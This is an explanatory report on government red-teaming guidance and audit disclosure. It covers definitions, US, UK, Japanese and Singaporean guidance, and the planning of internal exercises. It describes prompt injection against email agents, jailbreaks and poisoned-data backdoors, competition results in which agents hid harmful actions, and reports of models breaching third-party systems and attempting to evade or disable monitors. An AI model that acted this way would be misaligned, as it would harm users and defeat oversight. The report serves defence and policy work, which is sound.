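# Government guidance on internal AI red-teaming, and the publication of third-party security audits

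## What red-teaming, security audits and government guidance are

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it, with permission, to find out how it fails and how people could misuse it. Companies that build large AI models have their own staff do this before a release, which is called internal red-teaming, and they also bring in outsiders. A company can also undergo a third-party audit, in which an outside body with access to non-public information examines whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. Governments take an interest because the failures include helping people with biological weapons and with breaking into computer networks, and because most of what testers learn initially stays inside the company.

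A government must decide how hard developers should try to attack their own models, what they should target, which precautions they should take, and whether to advise or require this testing. Someone, whether the developer, the auditor, a regulator or a legislature, must also decide who sees what the testers and auditors find. A detailed account of a successful attack is as useful to anyone who wants to exploit the weakness as it is to the people who must fix it, so no single rule about openness will suit every finding.

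### Evaluation, red-teaming, penetration test, audit

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms and covers any measurement of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as counting how many of 500 chemistry questions it answers correctly. Red-teaming is evaluation in which the tester looks for failures. For example, a biologist might spend days rephrasing a request for advice on a pathogen until the chatbot stops refusing and answers.

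In a penetration test, a practice from computer security, specialists try to break into a particular system through its technical flaws, for example by getting from a company's public website to the customer database behind it. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from IBM's security staff that such a test lasts from a day to a few weeks, while a red-team exercise in the cybersecurity sense lasts from several weeks to more than a month and simulates a persistent opponent.

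An auditor can check a company's security without attacking anything. For example, a company might have promised that only staff who need a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) can access them. The auditor asks for the list of accounts with access, checks whether each person's job requires it, and reports whether the company has kept its promise.

In practice, people don't keep these terms distinct. In-Q-Tel is a technology investor that works for the US intelligence agencies. Its workshop slides, *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), describe AI red-teaming as a "time-bound evaluation of risks" and a line later refer to an "audit/red-team" as though it were one service. By contrast, in a pilot evaluation, the US standards agency NIST (2025) treated model testing, red-teaming and field testing as separate sources of evidence to combine.

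Red-teaming alone covers exercises that have little in common. Ee and colleagues sorted them into four types:

- In-house stress testing: Microsoft had 20 of its own experts probe GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot freely, then ran weekly sprints with more than 50.
- Third-party stress testing: OpenAI hired 50 outside experts for GPT-4, who put in 10 to 40 hours each at about $100 an hour.
- Crowdsourcing: at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, some 2,200 people each had 50 minutes to complete up to 21 tasks that involved making leading models misbehave.
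- Adversary simulation: the research organisation RAND set 14 teams of three to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and had experts in security and biology assess the plans.

Of these four exercises, only RAND's had a comparison group, so only it could show whether the model helped attackers more than a search engine would have. A crowd given 50 minutes each can find a wide range of odd failures, but the results reveal little about what a patient, well-funded group could do. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) asks whether red-teaming is concrete enough to build regulation around or is "a vague practice better suited to rallying than to rule-making". The four exercises suggest that an instruction to "red-team the model" requires so little that a developer could satisfy it in an afternoon, unless it specifies the kind of red-teaming, how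 long it should last and what threat it should test.

### Official definitions that conflict

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to military and cybersecurity practice. US officials have since broadened its meaning in one respect and narrowed it in another.

The Biden White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) broadened the term by defining AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* objects that this definition isn't limited to security and doesn't strictly require an attack. Testing a hiring tool for discrimination would qualify, for example. The order is no longer in force, but NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*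 repeats its wording.

In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), Spring and Bawa of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, define red-teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". Read literally, this excludes internal red-teaming, in which developers test their own systems. Yet the companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 promised "internal and external red-teaming". CISA itself has since used the term for internal testing. In October 2026, it published practices with NIST and the National Security Agency that call on operators of AI agents to red-team their own controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

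When a company says "we red-teamed the model", a reader who goes by Spring and Bawa's definition will assume the testers were independent, but they may have been colleagues of the people who trained it. Writing "internal" or "external" each time prevents this confusion.

### The company's defences and the model's behaviour

"Security audit" has a similar double meaning. It can mean an examination of the company, such as who can copy the weights, how quickly staff would notice an intruder, and whether an AI agent under test could reach the open internet. It can also mean an examination of the model, such as whether it keeps refusing under pressure and whether it will write working attack code for a stranger. The first meaning is stricter, and it is better to keep the term for that.

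A company can protect its model's weights well and still have a model that helps customers with harmful requests if they word them cleverly enough in the ordinary chat window. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports the same point from a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, that a technically secure system can still cause harm through its outputs or actions. Conversely, thieves can copy a model that refuses harmful requests, then retrain it to drop its refusals. Biden's order listed the measures protecting the weights and the red-team results as separate items.

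Spring and Bawa quote a related pair of definitions from NIST's glossary. Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to damage a system. Safety means that, under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The pairs overlap but do not match, since a model that gives in to a manipulative user has both a security problem and a safety problem.

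AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, make the separation harder to keep. In the October 2026 practices, the three agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident but the source of a control incident. If an outsider tricks the agent with planted text, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. When a company that runs such agents examines its defences, it has to consider what the model would do if it found a gap in them.

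### Why a patch rarely cures a model

In 2021 a flaw came to light in NGINX, a program that runs a large share of the world's web servers. Spring and Bawa use it as an example of how changing one or a few bytes of incoming data could give an attacker total control of a machine. The flaw was serious but ordinary. The maintainers could fix it by rewriting particular lines of code, and installing the update protected a server from that attack.

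A trained model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and Ee and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably trace what an individual weight contributes. Developers therefore correct behaviour with more training. When Ee and colleagues wrote in February 2024, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. They observe that this may make unsafe behaviour less frequent without removing it, that users can still "jailbreak" such models (talk them past their refusals), and that some models trained on deliberately poisoned data kept the planted behaviour afterwards. Training methods have changed since then, so this evidence cannot prove that every later method leaves as much unsafe behaviour.

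When training doesn't fix a weakness, a developer can put filters around the model, limit who may use it, keep dangerous material out of the next model's training data, or withdraw the model. Each measure reduces exposure, but someone who gets past the filter or steals the weights may still be able to exploit the weakness.

Spring and Bawa would dispute part of this contrast. They argue that AI testing is a branch of software testing, which has been practised for more than four decades, and that people exaggerate what is new about it. Conventional software can also kill. Flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. One cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen to run in the wrong order. Such errors are hard to reproduce and hard to trace to a line of code. Rice's theorem also implies that no general method can prove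 in advance that a program will behave as intended. These points are fair, and they give AI testers good reason to borrow from software engineers, but they concern finding faults rather than fixing them. Once engineers have located a race condition, they can rewrite the code that causes it, but a jailbreak often has no equivalent code to rewrite.

The difference affects publication. Security researchers customarily withhold the details of a flaw until a fix is released, but a flaw in a model may never be fixed completely enough to make publishing its details safe.

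### Advice, standards, promises and law

Governments can address developers through several instruments, which differ in what happens to a company that ignores them.

Guidance is official advice, and ignoring it carries no legal penalty. NIST calls the October 2026 practices a "voluntary document". A technical standard is an agreed specification precise enough to check whether a product or process conforms to it. One example is the international software testing standard that Spring and Bawa cite. Companies generally adopt standards by choice, unless a customer's contract or a statute requires them to. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise. Breaking it damages the company's reputation and may have further consequences if the promise misled customers. Law creates a duty that an authority or a court can enforce. An executive order doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because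 the president uses it to direct federal agencies and can reach private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted.

Voluntary guidance can become mandatory. In the 2023 order, Biden told officials to work towards making federal safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory, and he tied companies' reports to red-teaming guidance that NIST had yet to write. People who draft voluntary guidance should allow for the possibility that it will later be treated as a rule.

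A handful of public bodies recur in what follows:

- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's measurement and standards agency. Among much else, NIST (2025) published a common vocabulary of attacks on AI systems.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the part of NIST that deals with AI companies. It writes guidelines, signs voluntary testing agreements and runs unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI. The current name reflects an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes.
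- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend their networks, and by 2024 was receiving requests for penetration tests of language models.
- The NSA, or National Security Agency, is the US signals intelligence service and has its own Super Intelligence Security Center.
- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing advanced models, and has worked jointly with its American counterpart.
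- The Australian Signals Directorate is Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

### From the 2023 promises to the revoked order

In July 2023 seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, for a model's capacity to copy itself, and for bias. They promised to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who report problems, since weaknesses may survive "even after robust red-teaming". They also promised to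 publish safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, but each company could decide how much of its dangerous-capability evaluations it was "responsible to publicly disclose".

KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* noted that most of the companies already red-teamed internally. The change was that all of them agreed to let outside experts test systems before release. The Associated Press report in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that nobody had said who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. White House officials called the deal a "bridge to regulation", and its terms said it would last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

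Executive Order 14110 followed on October 30. Biden gave NIST 270 days to establish red-teaming guidelines. He also told the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act to require, within 90 days, reports from companies developing the most capable models. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies were to report how they protected the training process and the model weights, how the model performed in red-team tests, and what they had done about the results. Because the reports were due before NIST's guidelines, the order specified that companies should meanwhile report tests of whether a model could help non-state actors seeking biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events,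 or replicate itself. The requirement was to send the reports to the government, not to publish them.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule to carry this out, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, including those about red-team results, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other actions listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).

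The federal government has since partly restored its earlier policy, on a voluntary basis. In June 2026, after Anthropic had limited the release of a model that could find and exploit software flaws, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of new models. The order rules out using that framework to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Senator Mark Warner welcomed the testing but criticised the administration for revoking an earlier order that did some of the same things, The Record reported. The two orders do overlap, but Biden's required covered companies to report red-team results. Under the 2026 order, companies that choose to take part may face closer questions about those results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced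 Artificial Intelligence*.

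## What governments advise on red-teaming, and the choices in writing such advice

Biden's October 2023 executive order gave NIST until July 2024 to write red-teaming guidelines. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes a call for "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing". In July 2024 NIST published two documents that were much looser than such standards.

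NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1) is a catalogue of suggested actions for organisations that build or use systems that generate text, images or code. The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024) deals with general-purpose models capable enough that someone could use them to cause serious harm. Both documents treat red-teaming as one activity among many, and neither is a manual for it.

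The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, wrote a manual called *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), which covers planning and preparation, then the attacks, then a report with a plan for improvements. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority produced a *Starter Kit* for companies testing applications that run on language models.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network is a group of ten governments' AI institutes, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In October, the UK AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices the institute thinks developers of the most capable models need most urgently.

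| Document | Date | Audience | Advice on red-teaming and on sharing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1, *Generative AI Profile* | July 2024 | Organisations that build or use generative AI | Suggests red-teaming by experts, by members of the public, or by both. Disclosure of incidents is a main theme. |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | July 2024; second draft January 2025 | Developers of dual-use foundation models | Red-teaming is one way to measure the risk of misuse. Openness about that risk is one of seven objectives. |
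| Japan AI Safety Institute, red-teaming guide | September 2024; version 1.10 March 2025 | Developers and providers of AI systems | A three-stage process with sample documents, ending in a report and an improvement plan. |
| Singapore, *Starter Kit* | Consultation draft May 2025 | Companies that build applications on language models | Tests for resistance to hostile prompts, alongside invented facts, unwanted content and leaks of data. |
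| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | July 2026 | Third-party evaluators | Red-team testing is out of scope. Evaluators should state their objectives in their reports and record changes to a test. |
| UK AI Security Institute, statement on best practice | October 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | A list of urgent practices with no mandate behind it. It supports a government commitment to "appropriate transparency". |

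### Who the advice is for

A government can write red-teaming advice for everybody who builds or uses AI, or for one kind of reader. Advice for everybody reaches more organisations, because far more deploy models than train them, and a bank that sets up a chatbot carelessly can also do harm. NIST did this in AI 600-1. But each reader then has to work out which suggestions apply, and a company training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) has few problems in common with a bank.

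By contrast, the British government wrote *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) for frontier organisations only, ahead of the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023. It offered the document as a point of reference and had no plan to enact it as policy. It also encouraged those organisations to publish their own safety policies, so that outsiders could see how they were putting their voluntary commitments into practice.

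Singapore had a good reason for choosing application builders, as an example in the network's document shows. A company that uses a model to sort job applications may care most about not missing strong candidates or about not letting weak ones through. Its testers have to know which before they can tell whether the tool has failed. The company that trained the underlying model can't decide this for them, because it doesn't know what its customers will build.

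Guidance for people who test whole systems is also harder to write. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported a consensus that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but no settled best practice for doing so. By July Singapore's institute had published proposals that testers build environments resembling real use and judge how the system reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises these proposals.

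For version 1.10 of its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute red-teamed a working system that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. An attacker may be able to plant instructions in those documents, and testing the model alone would miss this route.

The network's members wrote for third-party evaluators because governments and businesses will need outside testers to help them decide how to adopt AI. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) also names organisations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses. A developer's own red team can borrow from the document, but it was written for other readers. One sign is that it assumes many of them will be short of money and computing power,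 which is seldom the main constraint at a large AI company.

### Which risks it covers

NIST's AI 600-1 lists twelve risks, ranging from help with chemical and biological weapons to bias, copyright infringement and environmental damage, while its AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse. Covering more risks makes a developer less likely to overlook a harm, but it also requires specialists in fields as different as microbiology and copyright law, and a developer that spreads a fixed budget over twelve risks will have too little time to test most of them thoroughly.

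A long list of risks also makes the guidance more likely to be revised when the government changes. In its July 2025 AI action plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation", "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and "climate change" from its framework, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Guidance limited to risks that American politicians agree on, such as chatbots helping people make nerve agents, is more likely to survive an election, but harms such as discrimination would then have to be covered elsewhere.

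The network's ten members agreed on advice with the narrowest scope of all. It covers tests that software can score, mostly tests of a model's capabilities. The members left out red-teaming, even when software can run it alone, such as by sending a model thousands of forbidden requests and counting the refusals. They also left out tests of agents and "human uplift" studies, which measure whether a model helps a person do more than an internet search would. They reasoned that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. They said they may cover the other areas later, and the AI Security Institute says agents are a priority.

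The scope of red-teaming also includes when it happens. Most early guidance dealt with risks that arise after customers have a model. In its October 2026 statement, the AI Security Institute argued that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that rapid progress had outpaced several practices companies use to manage them. Incidents that summer support this claim. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* recounts how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and how four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached third parties' systems. A developer that red-teams only the finished product will be too late to catch this kind of failure. ExecutiveGov reports that the three US agencies' ten voluntary practices deal specifically with incidents during training and evaluation.

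### Goals or methods

Guidance can set a goal, such as preventing any member of the public from getting working instructions for a nerve agent out of the model, and let developers decide how to meet it. Or it can specify the method, including how many testers to use, their training, their tools and how long they test. Setting a goal leaves developers free to use whatever attacks currently work best. Specifying the method makes it possible to compare companies, since testing for an afternoon and testing for six weeks will produce very different results for equally weak models.

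NIST organised the draft of AI 800-1 around goals, with recommended practices under each, while Japan's institute organised its guide around a procedure. The network's members gave the most detailed advice on method. For example, if a language model grades the answers, they advise evaluators to compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. They also advise inspecting the test questions by hand where possible, and considering whether the model being tested might have seen them in training, which would inflate its score.

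The network's advice to separate how testers obtain a model's answers from how they judge them would carry over well to red-teaming. Testers should always judge every model the same way, but they can vary the prompts when they want to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that happens to suit a model badly reveals little about its abilities. A guide to red-teaming could likewise fix what counts as a successful attack and let attackers adapt their methods to the system they are testing.

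Ee and colleagues proposed another compromise in their submission for IAPS (2024), a think tank. They recommended that NIST ask for several protective measures that fail independently, so that one weakness can't defeat them all. This leaves the choice of measures to the developer but still gives a red team something definite to test, namely whether a trick that gets past the model's trained refusals also gets past the filter behind them.

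NIST has taken a more exact approach to the security of the systems around a model. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including AI development, with drafts to follow in 2026. Checklists work better here than they do for red-teaming, because many controls can be checked with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a contractor's account can reach the model weights, while no such question can establish whether a red team tried hard enough.

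### How often to revise it

Frequent revision keeps advice current, but companies need time to hire, train and buy equipment, and they can't do that if the advice changes every quarter. The Japan AI Safety Institute published version 1.00 of its advice in September 2024 and version 1.10 six months later. It promised further revisions "as appropriate" because the field changes so quickly, but it didn't commit to a date. Version 1.10 was still the latest in August 2026, seventeen months after its release, which is a long time in AI.

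Guidance can also go out of date when a document it relies on changes. The network based its July 2026 guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests, and links to the first draft, which NIST (2026) described that February as recently released for comment. If NIST changes a recommendation, someone has to be responsible for checking the ten governments' joint advice against it.

The UK institute has put off formal technical standards because it first wants to work with developers on best practice that could inform them. This avoids fixing a method before anyone knows whether it works, but in the meantime a company can describe almost anything as best practice. Australia announced a different approach in November 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the government plans to legislate duties for frontier companies,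 including one to respond to updated standards as the technology changes, so the technical detail could change while the duty stayed the same. Australia has not yet published draft legislation, so it is too early to judge how well this would work.

### Whether anyone can check

A developer can follow voluntary advice carefully, carelessly or not at all, and outsiders often can't tell which. Governments can make this easier to check, without making the advice compulsory, by stating what records a company should be able to produce. The network's members ask evaluators who adjust a test during testing to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Someone who wasn't involved can then judge whether the final version was a fair test of the model.

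Japan's guide goes further by including sample deliverables. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, these are in a supplement to the main text, which covers general considerations, and an annex on carrying them out. An auditor could compare a company's paperwork with the samples to see what is missing. But good paperwork doesn't prove that the attacks were good, and a team that expects this comparison may put its effort into matching the samples instead of improving its attacks.

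In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada argued that evaluators should give enough information for others to understand and trust a result. It would let them hold back a few things, such as data sets on weapons or cyberattacks and details of successful jailbreaks. These exceptions cover much of what a red team produces, so the public would learn what a team set out to test and how, but would often have to take the most sensitive findings on trust.

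In Britain, who should check AI systems has become a political argument. The AI Security Institute wrote that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", and it has no power to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot legally make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They suggest that it help set requirements for firms that test AI, and that the UK Accreditation Service, which already accredits testing bodies in other fields, certify the firms that meet them. Certification would show that a tester is competent, but developers could still refuse to be tested.

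Others want legal obligations. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that ministers' wider plans of autumn 2026 contained "no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro reported. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a similar line in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Better-written guidance would not fill either gap, though a verifier with legal powers would still need an agreed account of what good testing involves.

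### The exercise NIST did not publish

Only one field test of this kind of guidance is publicly known. In October 2024, at a computer security conference in Virginia, NIST had teams attack several AI systems over two days, using AI 600-1 as their framework. WIRED reported the following August that the teams had found 139 ways to make the systems misbehave, as well as gaps in the framework, including some risk categories that NIST had defined too loosely for testers to use.

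NIST completed a report on the exercise but never released it. Unnamed sources told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies even under Biden, which suggests that the change of president was only part of the reason. Trump's July 2025 action plan then called for much the same kind of red-teaming as the unreleased report described.

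The number 139 is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the teams made or how serious each failure was. The systems may have been bad, or the failures may only reflect two days of attacks by skilled people. The problem with the categories matters more to anyone drafting guidance. If one tester files an answer under privacy and a colleague files the same answer under security, then counts from two teams, or from one team a year apart, don't measure the same thing. This is a drafting fault and is easy to fix. NIST had the evidence by the end of 2024 but did not publish the report, so Japan, Singapore and everyone else writing guidance at the time had to do without it.

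### The dispute over detail

Prescriptive advice ages quickly in a field that experts repeatedly describe as fast-moving. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls its account of testing practices in *Frontier Capability Assessments* a "snapshot". Its earlier brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, describes the science of measuring AI safety as still relatively immature. The Forum's members have an interest in saying this because they would have to carry out whatever governments prescribed. But the UK institute, which has no such interest, also regards important questions about testing as unsettled.

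The other complaint about detailed guidance is that it encourages box-ticking. A developer told to run a particular set of 500 attacks can train the model to resist those attacks and report success, even though other attacks still work. The network's members noticed a related danger in automated testing, where evaluators drift towards measuring what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know.

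But general advice doesn't prevent box-ticking either. A company decides for itself how much testing is appropriate, so it can follow the advice with very little work. This worry led Ee and colleagues to ask NIST to define and distinguish the different types of red-teaming.

People who prefer general advice can answer that competent assessors don't need a checklist, since financial auditors and building inspectors routinely use judgement. This answer would be stronger if AI had an established profession of assessors who would reach similar verdicts on the same evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose certified testing firms partly to create such a profession. Until it exists, governments that give general advice are mostly relying on the developer's judgement.

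The objection that detailed advice goes out of date applies only to some kinds of detail. A list of jailbreak prompts may be stale within weeks, but a definition of a successful attack can last for years, as can a rule that the team must record how long it spent and which methods it abandoned. Loose definitions troubled NIST's testers in 2024, and tightening them would not have tied anyone to a technique that would soon be outdated. Governments would do well to be strict about definitions, threats and records, and to put techniques in a dated annex that they can replace without revising the rest.

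Japan's guide comes closest to this design. Its weakness is that its central example is a single system that looks things up in documents. That example offers little guidance to a company deciding how long to test a frontier model for help with bioweapons. The network's members have not settled how much effort is enough either, even for simpler tests. They leave open whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing power still counts as good practice.

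France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first what decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The AI Security Institute summarises this advice. A government could ask every developer to write these answers down before the first attack, which would avoid having to fix a number. The requirement would add about a page of text and would not go out of date when attack methods did. It could also show a company that no result would delay the release.

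## Planning and running an internal red-team exercise

Most of what outsiders know about running these exercises comes from companies' own accounts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI chose outside testers and the version of the model they would see, gave them instructions and tools, and turned their findings into repeatable tests. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software security non-profit OWASP, sets out eight phases from planning to remediation.

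Neither OpenAI's steps nor OWASP's phases end with a decision on whether to release the model. A developer testing its own model has to make that decision, and much of the planning is about making sure the results can affect it. Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads customers' email and acts on it.

### Start from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harms the company wants to prevent and working backwards to the ways someone could cause them. For the email assistant, the harms might include a leaked medical letter, a payment to a fraudster or a missed contract deadline. Starting with the attacks the team already knows is quicker, but it tends to produce a list of attacks that nobody can connect to customer harm. What to test also depends on what the model can do. A small model that can't decode base64, a common way of encoding data, doesn't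 need testing against instructions hidden in base64.

The team then decides whom to imitate. A scammer might send the customer an email containing hidden instructions to the assistant (an indirect prompt injection). An ordinary customer might also trigger a failure by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than an attacker extracting the same output on purpose. Microsoft's testers therefore also play people with no bad intent, such as a chatbot user who has lost a relative or is thinking about self-harm.

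The results of a red-team exercise depend heavily on how much the attacker is assumed to know. In late 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISSI (then called CAISI) and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 contestants tried to plant instructions in the emails, web pages and code that AI agents read. Contestants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real scammer would usually know much less, so the results are an upper bound on how often a single attack of this kind would work. Assuming such a well-informed attacker is suitable when a company is deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough, but predicting how many customers will be defrauded requires a more realistic assumption.

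A short list of harms gives testers enough time for each one, while an open brief lets them find harms nobody listed. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o discovered that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, which few people would have thought to list. But *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found that some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. A company can assign most of the hours to listed harms and reserve the rest for exploration. If nearly all the findings still involve one easily produced harm, the team has probably neglected the others.

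### Choose the version to attack

Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the weights. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early versions are harder to use, may not show everything the finished model can do, and often need special setup by engineers. The version with all its safeguards is much closer to what customers will use, but it arrives late, when fixing a serious problem may delay the launch. Testing after release is the most realistic option, but it does not protect the first users.

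A developer of a highly capable model needs to test it both with and without safeguards, because a weak result in one condition doesn't replace testing in the other. The usual mistake is to test one version of the model and release another. Signs of this are that the model identifier in the test logs doesn't match the released product's, and that nobody can say what changed between the two versions.

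Ahmad and colleagues wrote in 2024 about models being prepared for release to customers. In their October 2026 practices, the US agencies call for a structured risk assessment earlier, before a training run or evaluation starts, the National Law Review reports. They also ask operators to red-team the monitors that watch an agent, according to The Vanguard USA. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable those systems.

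The company also has to choose between attacking the model alone and attacking the whole product. Testing the model alone is simpler, and the results apply to every product built on it. But this approach misses ordinary software flaws. Microsoft's team found that one video-processing service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file and reach internal systems without manipulating the AI model.

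A model's settings are part of its version too. In Gray Swan's later tests, 35% of a fixed set of attacks worked on the Chinese model Kimi K2, compared with 30% on the variant that reasons step by step before it answers. A company that tests its model with reasoning on but sells a cheaper version with it off may overstate its product's resistance to attacks.

### Define failure before the first attack

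In most of the Gray Swan scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's reply. Contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, so a definition that ignored concealment would have nearly doubled its rate. Either definition can be right, because concealment matters if the user could notice the problem and undo it, but once the email assistant has sent money to a fraudster, disclosing it afterwards helps little.

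Teams can also apply different definitions of success without noticing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes tests of defences by human and automated attackers. A human attack counted as successful only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while an automated attack required only the attacker's task. Comparing the two success rates directly would therefore underrate the human attackers.

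When testing conversations, the company has to choose between grading each reply, which is easier to automate, and grading the whole exchange. In a paper dated November 13, 2026, Anthropic argued for grading the whole exchange, because a user can extract harmful advice through a series of questions that each look innocent. Anthropic fails the model if any reply in the simulated conversation is inappropriate. It also wants tests to count unnecessary refusals. Otherwise, Business Standard explains, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well without helping people who need it.

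The company should also decide in advance how much failure it will accept, because managers who set the threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just above them. Dated documents will show when the threshold was set. A threshold of zero would have blocked all 13 models, since contestants broke every one. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow a more realistic goal from cybersecurity, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This works for fraud, where the gain is money, but someone who wants to kill thousands of people with a nerve agent may not be deterred by cost. For nerve agents, a company has good reason to delay release if there is even one reliable method of attack.

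The team cannot define a failure in advance if nobody has imagined it, so it can keep a separate category for unexpected failures, grade them afterwards and report them apart from the planned tests.

### Choose the people, the hours and the access

A company's own staff can start early, work with trade secrets and learn the product thoroughly, but they may share the designers' assumptions about how people will use it. Outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks and have less reason to soften their criticism, though they need time to learn the system. Microsoft has moved towards using more outsiders. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts.

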